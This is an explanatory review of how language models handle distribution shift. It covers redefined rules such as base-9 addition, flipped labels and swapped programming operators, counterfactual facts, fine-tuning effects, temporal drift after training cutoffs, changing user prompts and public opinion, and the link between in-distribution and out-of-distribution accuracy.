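Arithmetic depended on induction heads even when the problems were familiar. Switching off 250 of them cut Llama3-70B's accuracy from 89% to 51% on GSM8K, and from 96% to 51% on a variation similar to GSM-Symbolic, with new numbers and with symbols in place of names. With 250 random heads switched off instead, the model scored 87% and 94%. This may be because step-by-step solutions have to copy earlier results into later calculations.

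Large models have many heads of both kinds, and Song and colleagues propose that they exchange information through a shared part of the model's internal representation. In copying tests, swapping the W_QK matrices among induction heads made little difference, but replacing them with matrices from other heads greatly reduced the probability of the right token. Removing the shared part from a quarter of all heads sharply lowered accuracy, while keeping only that part in those heads lowered it only slightly. This would explain how heads with different jobs can work together on new text, but the experiments cover only copying and similarly simple patterns, and do not test how a model chooses its next operation.

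## Redefined rules: when the right answer to the same input changes

A cipher or an altered school problem changes the form of a task but keeps the rule that determines the answer. A test can instead keep the question and redefine the rule. In ordinary arithmetic, 36 + 47 is 83. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the left-hand digit counts nines instead of tens, so the sum goes as follows:

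1. 6 + 7 is thirteen, which is one nine and four. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. 3 + 4 + 1 is eight. Write 8.

The answer is 84. Converting to base ten confirms it, because 36 stands for 33, 47 stands for 43, and 84 stands for their total, 76.

Nearly all the sums in a model's training text are presumably in base ten, so training gives the model a strong bias towards answering 83. If the prompt specifies base 9, the model has to override that bias.

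### Is the rule part of the input?

If the input is only "36 + 47", switching from base 10 to base 9 is a concept shift, because the right answer changes. But the base is given in the prompt, so a model that used the whole prompt would face only covariate shift, from common combinations of question and rule to rare ones.

A model that answers 83 anyway has made a concept-shift error, but this doesn't prove that the combination was absent from training. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on redefined rules. They note that base-9 addition is not new and that they cannot tell how often a model has seen it.

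### Addition in other bases

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2 two-digit sums in five bases, 1,000 per base. A model might fail only because it doesn't understand what "base 9" means, so they added a control that asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. The last column is for prompts that also contained 16 worked examples.

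| Base | Direct answer | Step by step | Control: next number | Step by step, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 usually understood the new base but often could not add in it. The other three models scored below 10% in base 9, but they also did worse on the control, where Claude got only 47.5% right. They may therefore have failed partly because they did not understand the rule.

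Claude's direct answers were right for 99.8% of the sums in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, as one would expect from a model that always added in base 10. Such a model would get about 24% of randomly chosen base-9 sums right, because sums that need no carrying, such as 23 + 45 = 68, have the same answer in both bases. The test evidently contained few sums of this kind.

Altered tasks can also be inherently harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. But sums in base 8 are longer still, and GPT-4 did much better on them. A single worked example raised its step-by-step accuracy to 97.3% in base 8, compared with 48.1% in base 9. This is probably because programmers use bases 8 and 16, which makes them more common in text than bases 9 and 11.

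GPT-4's results on longer sums suggest that it was doing more than recalling answers. Its accuracy in base 9 fell from 38.6% for two-digit numbers to 14.6% for four-digit ones. This is close to the accuracy expected if the model added column by column with a fixed chance of error in each, which is about 0.386², or 14.9%. In base ten, accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 83.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorised more of the base-ten answers, and conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model.

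### Other altered tasks

Addition was one of 11 tasks. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent on some of the others, with step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a Python program does | positions count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
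| Completing a trio in the card game SET | two numbers must match and one differ | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | north and south swap | 98.0 | 71.0 | 100 |
| Giving the coordinates of objects | all directions turn by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100 |

On the chess task, GPT-4 did little better than the 50% expected from guessing when judging openings from the new starting position, even though it could identify where the pieces stood.

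GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models on the usual version but did surprisingly poorly when the directions were turned by 180°, scoring the lowest of the four. PaLM-2 scored 91% on the same altered questions, compared with 84% on the usual version, so the altered task can't be very hard in itself. Models differ in how strongly they default to the usual directions.

Expectations from training also affect how models judge logical arguments when the task has not been altered. Wu and colleagues asked the models which premises and conclusions in a logic dataset were true in the real world. The models judged arguments more accurately when the premises were true, and when the conclusion's real-world truth matched the correct answer about whether it followed from the premises. A model that used only the rules of logic would be equally accurate regardless of what was true in the real world.

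### Flipped labels

The new rule can also be implicit. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, wrote prompts containing 32 examples, all with the wrong label. With film reviews, for example, they swapped the labels "positive" and "negative". The model then had to label a new item. They averaged accuracy over six tasks with two labels each.

Wei and colleagues flipped the labels on the examples in the prompt but scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples gets a low score. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with normal examples and 22.5% with flipped ones. Completely reversing its usual answers would have given 9.7%. Small models gave roughly the same answers with either set of examples. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override expectations learned in training emerges as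 models get larger.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. With flipped labels, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, which has about 175 billion parameters, fell only to chance, and Wei and colleagues count it as "small" because it behaved like the small models. The sizes of OpenAI's later models are not public. The cleanest comparison is within Google's PaLM family, whose models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and the same training data. PaLM's accuracy with flipped labels fell as low as 31%.

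Small models may also have less evidence that the labels are flipped. If a model classifies reviews correctly 90% of the time, about 29 of the 32 labels will contradict its own classifications and 3 will agree with them. Each contradiction favours the flipped rule by 0.9/0.1 = 9 to 1, and each agreement counts equally against it, so the odds in favour exceed 10²⁴ to 1. For a model that is right only 60% of the time, the 32 examples typically give odds of about 13 to 1, which a modest expectation from training could outweigh. A failure to flip can therefore result from a poor grasp of the task as well as from a strong expectation.

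Wei and colleagues separated the two to some extent by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar", about which a model should have no expectations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which suggests that the small models were bad at learning any rule from examples. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, raised the accuracy of the smallest PaLM model with "foo" and "bar" by 9.6 points, but none of the instruction-tuned PaLM models fell below guessing when the labels were flipped. The tuning had improved the models' learning from examples, but it had increased their reliance on the labels' expected meanings even more.

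More examples do not necessarily solve the problem. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the usual ones, even at the largest number of examples it used for each model and task.

### A programming language with swapped operators

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *PLSemanticsBench*, a benchmark built around a small version of the programming language C. The prompt contains the language's complete formal semantics, the rules for each step of a program's execution, so the model does not need to infer them from examples. The usual rule for "+" applies once both sides have become numbers, v₁ and v₂, and replaces the expression with their sum, v₁ + v₂.

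The benchmark has three versions of the rules:

- In the standard version, every symbol has its usual meaning.
- In the swapped version, pairs of operators exchange meanings: "+" subtracts and "−" adds, "*" divides and "/" multiplies, "<" means "greater than" and ">" means "less than". Equality and inequality also change places, as do "and" and "or".
- In the third version, symbols from the rare Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, but the programs do the same thing as before.

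Suppose a is 8 and b is 2, and the program is

`if (a > b) { a = a + b } else { a = a * b }`

Under the standard rules, a becomes 10. Under the swapped rules, ">" means "less than", so the condition is false and the program runs the second instruction. That instruction uses "*", which now means division, so a becomes 4. A model that applied the new meaning of ">" but not of "*" would answer 16.

Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. Given a formal rule, a model had to choose the matching English description from five options, and vice versa. Most models scored close to 100% on both tasks, including with the altered rules.

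The main task is to predict the final values of a program's variables. The table gives accuracy in per cent for all 11 models on 162 short programs that people adapted from coding exercises. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, K and small-step semantics, and the second divides execution into finer steps. The first four are not reasoning models, and their scores are for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. DS stands for DeepSeek.

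| Model | No rules given | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DS-Qwen 14B | 65 | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
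| DS-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DS-Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

High accuracy under the standard rules is weak evidence of rule-following, because the models did nearly as well without any rules. With swapped operators, six of the 11 models scored 8% or less in both notations, but the same six scored 27% to 59% with the new symbols. They could evidently use definitions to some extent, but not when a familiar symbol suggested another meaning.

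The gap between the two altered versions may slightly exaggerate this conflict, because expectations from training mislead the model when operators are swapped but can help it when the symbols are new. A program with new symbols still does what programs usually do, so a model can sometimes guess that an unknown symbol between a loop counter and the number 1 means addition. The swapped programs also perform different calculations, which may be easier or harder.

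Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost no accuracy on the short programs, and GPT-5-mini kept about four fifths of its accuracy. Some models can therefore override the usual meanings, but this can depend on how the rules are written. With the same swapped operator meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71% when the rules were written in K and 7% when they were written in small-step semantics, while o3-mini did better with small-step semantics.

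Even the best models failed on longer and more complex programs. The researchers used a language model to translate some of these programs from competition solutions and generated others automatically. This table gives accuracy in per cent with the rules written in K.

| Programs | Median length | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard | Gemini 2.5 Pro: swapped | Gemini 2.5 Pro: new symbols | GPT-5-mini: standard | GPT-5-mini: swapped | GPT-5-mini: new symbols |
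|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by people | 19 lines | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Translated | 106 lines | 94 | 85 | 91 | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| Generated | 794 lines | 69 | 26 | 49 | 51 | 14 | 23 |

The generated programs run for about as many steps as the translated ones (a median of 190 compared with 180) but have far more nesting and more dependencies between variables. Accuracy also fell under the standard rules, so redefinition explains only part of the decline. The additional loss with swapped operators grew from 3 to 43 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model may follow a new rule in a short program but revert to the old one in a demanding program, where it has to apply the rule many times while keeping track of other things.

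In a further task, models had to write out the entire execution, with every rule and every intermediate value. Only four models produced any completely correct traces, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 35%. Its accuracy was no lower with altered rules than with standard ones, so the difficulty here was the length and detail of the answer rather than a conflict with the usual meanings.

All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so these scores do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

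### Words with a temporary meaning

A wrong answer is a crude measure of a trained expectation, because the expectation may weaken the right answer without overturning it. In Wang (2026), *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, the measure is a change in probability. One prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", and the familiar association is "hospital". A control prompt gives the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". For each prompt, Wang calculated

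S = log P("forest") − log P("hospital").

The interference is S for the control minus S for "doctor". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, S was 8.0 for "doctor" and averaged 16.6 over six control words, so the interference was 8.6. The odds in favour of "forest" were about 3,000 to 1 for "doctor" and 17 million to 1 for the controls. The model would almost certainly answer correctly in both cases, so an accuracy test would not detect the difference.

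Wang tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and found interference on average in each. The model averages ranged from 1.3 to 2.7, equivalent to dividing the odds by 4 to 15. Interference was greatest for arbitrary redefinitions, averaging 4.0, and smallest when a word took on its opposite meaning, such as "small" for "big", averaging 1.2.

Wang measured the trained expectation by asking for a related word without giving any definition. The more a model preferred "hospital" to "forest" in this prompt, the greater the interference usually was after the redefinition. For arbitrary redefinitions, each unit of preference on the log scale came with 0.2 units of interference, so the models overcame most of a strong association. The relation did not hold for opposites.

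Larger models and instruction-tuned models showed less interference, other things being equal. With flipped labels, however, instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to change its answers. Instruction tuning may teach a model to follow an explicit definition without making it more likely to infer a strange rule from examples.

Wang also examined the internal activations of five of the smaller models, using prompts that gave words their opposite meanings. Copying activations from the control prompt at three points (the defined word, its new meaning and the later question) restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. Taking the activations for the new meaning from an unrelated prompt restored much less of the margin, although it still lowered the probability of the familiar answer. The model therefore has to retain the new association as well as suppress the old one.

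### Changed facts

Some questions require a model to set aside one fact it learned in training while using another. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example, "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

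In one study, GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) answered yes-or-no questions about causes. Their accuracy was at least 90% when the prompt agreed with their prior knowledge, but fell close to 50%, the level of guessing, when the prompt contradicted it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples with explanations helped only slightly.

As with the irrelevant statements in school problems, a low score here may reflect disagreement about the question as well as failure to accept the premise. In one example, the premise is that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, and the question is whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cactuses. The intended answer is yes, because larger deserts have room for more cactuses. But the premise doesn't rule out that rain still damages cactuses, so a careful reader could defend either answer, an ambiguity that doesn't arise when an operator is redefined.

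### When fine-tuning fixes the rule

A model can acquire expectations from fine-tuning as well as from pretraining. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) studied this with a card game in which the player must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always specified the values.

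With a king, a 7, a 5 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 7 + 5 + 2 = 24. Under the test rule the king counts as 13, so the same sum comes to 27 and the player needs a different expression, such as 7 × 5 − 13 + 2 = 24.

Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on given solutions with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model wrote its own solutions and an automatic checker rewarded correct ones. They used an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that can also process images. In a second task, the model had to find a route through city streets. It gave compass directions such as "north" in training and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent under the new rules. For the navigation task, this is the share of individual steps the model got right.

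| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

SFT removed most of the model's ability to use the new rule, while RL slightly improved it. The model could already navigate well with relative directions, so SFT on compass directions replaced that ability with an expectation of compass directions.

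Neither SFT nor RL would have penalised a model that ignored the card values in the prompt, because a king was worth 10 in every training game. As in the DataAlchemy experiments, the training data fitted two rules equally well, "use the values in the prompt" and "a king is 10". SFT may have favoured the second because it trains the model to reproduce solutions in which the king is always 10. RL probably improved the model's arithmetic without weakening its use of the prompt. SFT on games with varied card values might have avoided the problem.

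The title's contrast between memorising and generalising is therefore too broad. The gain in the card game was only 3.5 points, and the model still failed on 85% of the games. RL also depended on SFT, because Chu and colleagues first needed some supervised training to make the model answer in a stable format. *Select and Improve*, described in the previous section, found a similar dependence on earlier fine-tuning.

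The later *PLSemanticsBench* results allow a rough comparison of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek made DS-Qwen 32B by supervised fine-tuning on the output of a larger reasoning model, while QwQ 32B's training relied on RL. Both started from Qwen models of the same size. With swapped operators, QwQ 32B scored 71% and DS-Qwen 32B 21% in K, but they scored only 7% and 3% in small-step semantics. The models' training data also differed, so this is only weak evidence that RL helps, and QwQ 32B's advantage in K did not carry over to small-step semantics.

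## Text and facts from after the training cutoff

The passage of time causes both covariate shift and concept shift. New topics and words change the inputs. Training data that ended in 2018 did not contain the word "Covid-19", but the rule for deciding whether a headline is about medicine was the same in 2020, so headlines about the pandemic were a covariate shift. A concept shift occurs when the right answer to a question changes but its wording doesn't, as with the earlier question about the president of France.

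Test answer keys go out of date in the same way. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) checked five popular tests of factual accuracy against current facts and found that a considerable portion of the questions were outdated. On these questions, a model loses marks for giving the current answer and gains them for giving the old one.

In an early measurement, Lazaridou and colleagues showed in *Mind the Gap* (2021) that language models do worse on text from after their training cutoff. Thomas, Block and Goldblum have since measured, in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), how web text changes from year to year and how much worse a model performs as a result.

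### Web text since 2013

Thomas and colleagues examined three pretraining datasets: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and start in 2013. FineWeb-Edu ends in 2025, DCLM-Baseline in 2022 and Nemotron-CC in 2024.

In each collection, the median document became longer over the years and the text became easier to compress. The mix of subject areas and parts of speech moved almost steadily away from that of 2013. To track meaning, the researchers used a model that turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for each year and measured each average's distance from the 2013 average. Over the whole period, the drift within one collection was roughly as large as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013.

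Some of this drift comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. The sharpest yearly change in subject areas came in 2017, when the archive expanded its coverage and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. More recently, text written by language models may also have contributed. The share of text that an automatic detector attributed to language models was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of words such as "delve". The other trends began years earlier, so machine-written text can't be their main cause.

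### The cost of a gap between training and test dates

For each year of each collection, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens. Let L(s, t) be the average loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. Some years' text is harder to predict than others', so they measured the excess over a model trained on the test year itself:

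excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

In all three collections, the excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. Deployment always follows the order with the larger excess loss, because developers train on past text and people use the model later.

Thomas and colleagues remark only that the asymmetry makes sense because time runs one way, and they do not test an explanation. A simple calculation suggests one. If every model learned its own year's distribution perfectly, the excess loss would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two years,

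Σₓ p_test(x) · log[ p_test(x) / p_train(x) ],

which is not symmetric. Suppose that a new word makes up one in 10,000 words in the later year and one in 10 million in the earlier year, and count all other words together as a single alternative. Testing the earlier model on later text then costs 0.00059 per word, while testing the later model on earlier text costs 0.00010, about a sixth as much. The earlier model gives the new word almost no probability and pays for it at every occurrence. The later model only wastes a little probability on a word that hardly ever appears.

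Words that fall out of use have the opposite effect, so this explanation works only if new words have a larger effect than disappearing ones. That is plausible because people keep writing about past events. Common Crawl also groups pages by when it collected them, so a later year can include pages written much earlier.

These losses mix covariate shift and concept shift, because in next-word prediction each word is first the answer and then part of the input for the next word. A new topic (covariate shift) and a new prime minister's name after a familiar phrase (concept shift) both raise the loss, and their contributions can't be separated using the average alone.

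As material gets newer, a model's accuracy can fall on one task and rise on another. Thomas and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, scientific papers with the citations removed and asked them to put the right ones back. Accuracy was lower for more recent papers, but on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both versions did better on the more recent articles. Either trend may have a cause other than a shift away from the training data. Recent papers could cite more works, for example, which would give the models more candidates to choose from.

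More generally, old scores were a poor guide to new ones. The researchers tested 19 open models (counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately) on 12 dated datasets, then predicted each year's score from earlier years. Predictions based on the average of all earlier scores were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, and those based on the previous year's score alone by 2.0. When the models assigned papers to subject categories by title, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average of earlier scores in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3 32B with reasoning scored best in 10 of them.

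### Forecasting questions after a model's release

*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FreshBench, which tests models on text and events from before and after their release. For text, the measure was bits per character, a model's total loss on a passage divided by the passage's length in characters. This allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. The figure generally rose over time on BBC news, meaning that the models predicted newer articles less well, but it stayed almost flat on new Wikipedia articles.

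The difference probably comes from what the articles are about. GPT-4o classified a sample of each and judged 92% of the BBC texts to be about recent events and 98% of the Wikipedia texts to be about historical subjects. A new article on the history of India, for example, may contain mostly old information. New text can even become easier to predict, as abstracts and papers on the arXiv research archive did around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happened because researchers had begun to write more like language models.

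For events, they used multiple-choice questions from forecasting sites, such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on a given date. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

| Model | Questions from before release | Questions from July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60 | 36 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 66 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53 | 36 |
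| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 24 |

All these drops are statistically significant except Llama 3.1 405B's. But they reflect the difficulty of forecasting as well as both kinds of shift, because a model may have read the outcome of an event from before its release, whereas it has to predict the outcome of a later one. The timing supports this explanation. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 60% to 39% in the first two-month period and was still at 36% more than a year later. Drift in language or events would have lowered its accuracy more gradually.

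The boundary is also imprecise, because Zhu and colleagues divided the questions by each model's release date instead of its training cutoff, which comes earlier. Some questions from just before release were therefore about events after the cutoff. This may partly explain why 21 of 30 models did significantly better on questions from five to seven years before release than on those from the last 20 months. Another likely reason is that people had written more about the older events by the cutoff.

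### Changes in what users ask

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how user prompts change over time, a shift that a developer can see in its own records. They took 479,000 English prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and sorted them by date into 12 equal groups, which they call months. Later prompts tended to be longer and have more detailed formatting instructions. For example, an early prompt asked for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one set out a structure for writing prompts for an image generator.

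The shift between earlier and later prompts can be measured with a score called MAUVE, which groups texts with similar content and compares how often each group occurs in two collections. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average.

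The researchers then fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on earlier prompts and the answers OpenAI's models had given. They also fine-tuned the same models on an equal number of examples drawn from both the earlier months and later ones, up to and including the test month. GPT-4o judged which model answered the test month's prompts better. The models trained only on older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%, with most of the rest tied. Excluding ties, the models trained with newer data won about 54% of the time.

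Fine-tuning on outdated prompts therefore hurt performance, but only modestly. The paper's main figure, an average loss rate of 73%, comes mostly from two other comparisons. Models fine-tuned on one user group's prompts lost 88% of the time on another group's, and the loss rate between regions was the same. The MAUVE score between user groups was 0.61, which indicates less shift than over time, yet the loss rate was twice as high. A developer can use MAUVE to detect that prompts have changed, but not to predict how much worse a model will perform.

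Seegmiller and Preum describe the change in prompts as covariate shift. Most of the shift is probably of this kind, but their design does not rule out concept shift. The answers used for fine-tuning came from several OpenAI models, and if the mix of models changed from month to month, the answers to similar prompts may have changed too.

### Changes in public opinion

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating concept shift. The test drew on two international survey programmes that have repeated the same questions over many years. It used 10,360 pairs, each covering one question in one country in two survey years between 1985 and 2022. A model had to predict what percentage of people chose each option. The two prompts in a pair were identical except for the year.

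To compare two sets of answers, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the options into account. Let F(j) be the share of people who chose option j or an earlier one. With K evenly spaced options,

W = [ |F_old(1) − F_new(1)| + … + |F_old(K−1) − F_new(K−1)| ] / (K − 1).

In 1996, 1.0% of respondents in Bangladesh called army rule a very good way to govern, 5.8% called it fairly good, 23.1% fairly bad and 70.1% very bad. In 2018 the figures were 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9%. The cumulative shares differ by 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, so W is their average, about 0.25. "Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test based only on the most common answer would not have detected the change.

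Saha and colleagues tested six models, leaving out the quarter of questions on which each model's predictions did not fit any survey year well. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The last column leaves out pairs for which the model made identical predictions.

| Change in survey answers (W) | Both years predicted to within 0.10 | Identical predictions for both years | Median ratio of predicted to observed change |
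|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.10 | 66.4% | 15.8% | 0.60 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 37.0% | 11.8% | 0.38 |
| 0.20 or more | 19.5% | 10.3% | 0.26 |

When attitudes were stable, GPT-5.4 predicted both years to within 0.10 in 80.3% of pairs. The other five models also underestimated the largest changes, with median ratios of 0.27 to 0.40. Part of the decline in the ratio from row to row is expected, because it would occur even if a model predicted the same small change for every question. But a model whose predictions closely matched public opinion would have a ratio near 1 in every row.

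The models usually predicted the direction of large changes (W of at least 0.10) correctly, but accuracy varied by subject. They were right for 94% of pairs about family but only 45% to 52% of pairs about democracy, social inequality or work, partly because they often predicted no change. Sometimes they predicted the opposite of the real change, as Llama 3.3 70B did for the importance of religion in India. All six models also predicted a noticeable change in 30% to 36% of the pairs in which opinion had hardly moved.

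The last surveys date from 2022, before the release of any of the six models, so these errors are not simply due to missing text from after the cutoff. The models seem to blend different periods. They also had to give the percentages immediately and might have done better with time to reason.

### What a date, a document or newer training data can repair

A date in the prompt can indicate which of several answers applies, if the model has learned them all. Saha and colleagues measured how much a date helps by asking each question with and without the year. Where opinion had changed by 0.20 or more, naming the older year brought predictions closer to that year's survey by 0.03 to 0.05 on average. Naming the newer year made almost no difference, even though predictions without a date were closest to the newest survey less than half the time. Where opinion had changed by less than 0.10, naming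 either year made predictions slightly worse on average in all six models.

Giving a model the date does not supply facts missing from its training data. A developer can add such facts through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents or the web and puts relevant passages into the prompt. As with a redefined rule, putting the current answer in the prompt turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. Retrieval can also help with forecasts, and Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues in which adding news articles significantly improved a model's predictions.

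Retrieval works only if someone has recorded the answer, the search finds a current document, and the model uses that document rather than the answer it learned in training. Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of the questions whose answers have changed, and the model then follows the document 95% of the time. If it otherwise gives the old answer, it will be right on 85.5% of those questions. If only 5% of all questions have changed answers, the remaining errors lower overall accuracy by about 0.7 points, so they would be hard to notice in an average over all questions. Even with the right document, the model must still interpret any unfamiliar words and topics in it.

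Newer training data can help with both kinds of shift. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to identify the underlying weakness in reported software vulnerabilities. Training on only the most recent year's reports gave 2.6 points higher accuracy on the following year's reports than training on the same number sampled from all earlier years. In pretraining, using only the last five years of web text usually improved predictions of the next year's web pages and biomedical abstracts, but did not clearly help with arXiv papers. The researchers advise sampling older text less often but not discarding it, because earlier work found that repeating old data helps a model retain what it has learned.

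## Does a better score on familiar data mean a better score on unfamiliar data?

The 100 BERT models described earlier, which differed only in random details of their training, had almost the same accuracy on MultiNLI, but their accuracy on one kind of HANS pair ranged from 5% to 55%. Across models that differ in design, size and amount of training, in-distribution and OOD accuracy usually rise together. An average over a whole test set can hide harmful shortcuts, though this pattern has encouraged the view that they are rare in practice.

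### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For models trained on the same dataset, they plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from that dataset against its accuracy on a different dataset. The points usually lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line.

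In-distribution and OOD accuracy follow a straight line only when both are plotted on a probit scale. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, in-distribution accuracy explained 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy among 1,060 models tested on a re-creation of a well-known set of small photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, on more data or with different settings moved it along the line but not off it.

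Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues used in 2020, is a model's OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts for it:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b),

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. Suppose that a is 0.8 and b is −0.3. A model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy should then score Φ(0.5), or 69.1%, on the OOD data. If it scores 75%, its effective robustness is 5.9 points. A model with 97.7% in-distribution accuracy should score Φ(1.3), or 90.3%. If two models score exactly what the line predicts, neither has any effective robustness, although the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data is 15.0 points for the first and only 7.4 for the second. A smaller drop can therefore come simply from being a better model overall.

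The pattern has exceptions. Models that identified tumours in tissue samples with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues tested only images, but they cite a similar linear pattern on a test set that other researchers rebuilt for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Early results for pretrained language models

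*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained models such as BERT with older kinds of model on seven language datasets. The pretrained models lost much less accuracy on OOD data. Larger models were not necessarily more robust, but more diverse pretraining data could help. The smaller drop does not by itself show effective robustness, because the pretrained models may also have been more accurate on familiar data.

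The advantage also depended on the data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained models were less robust than older ones on noisy data.

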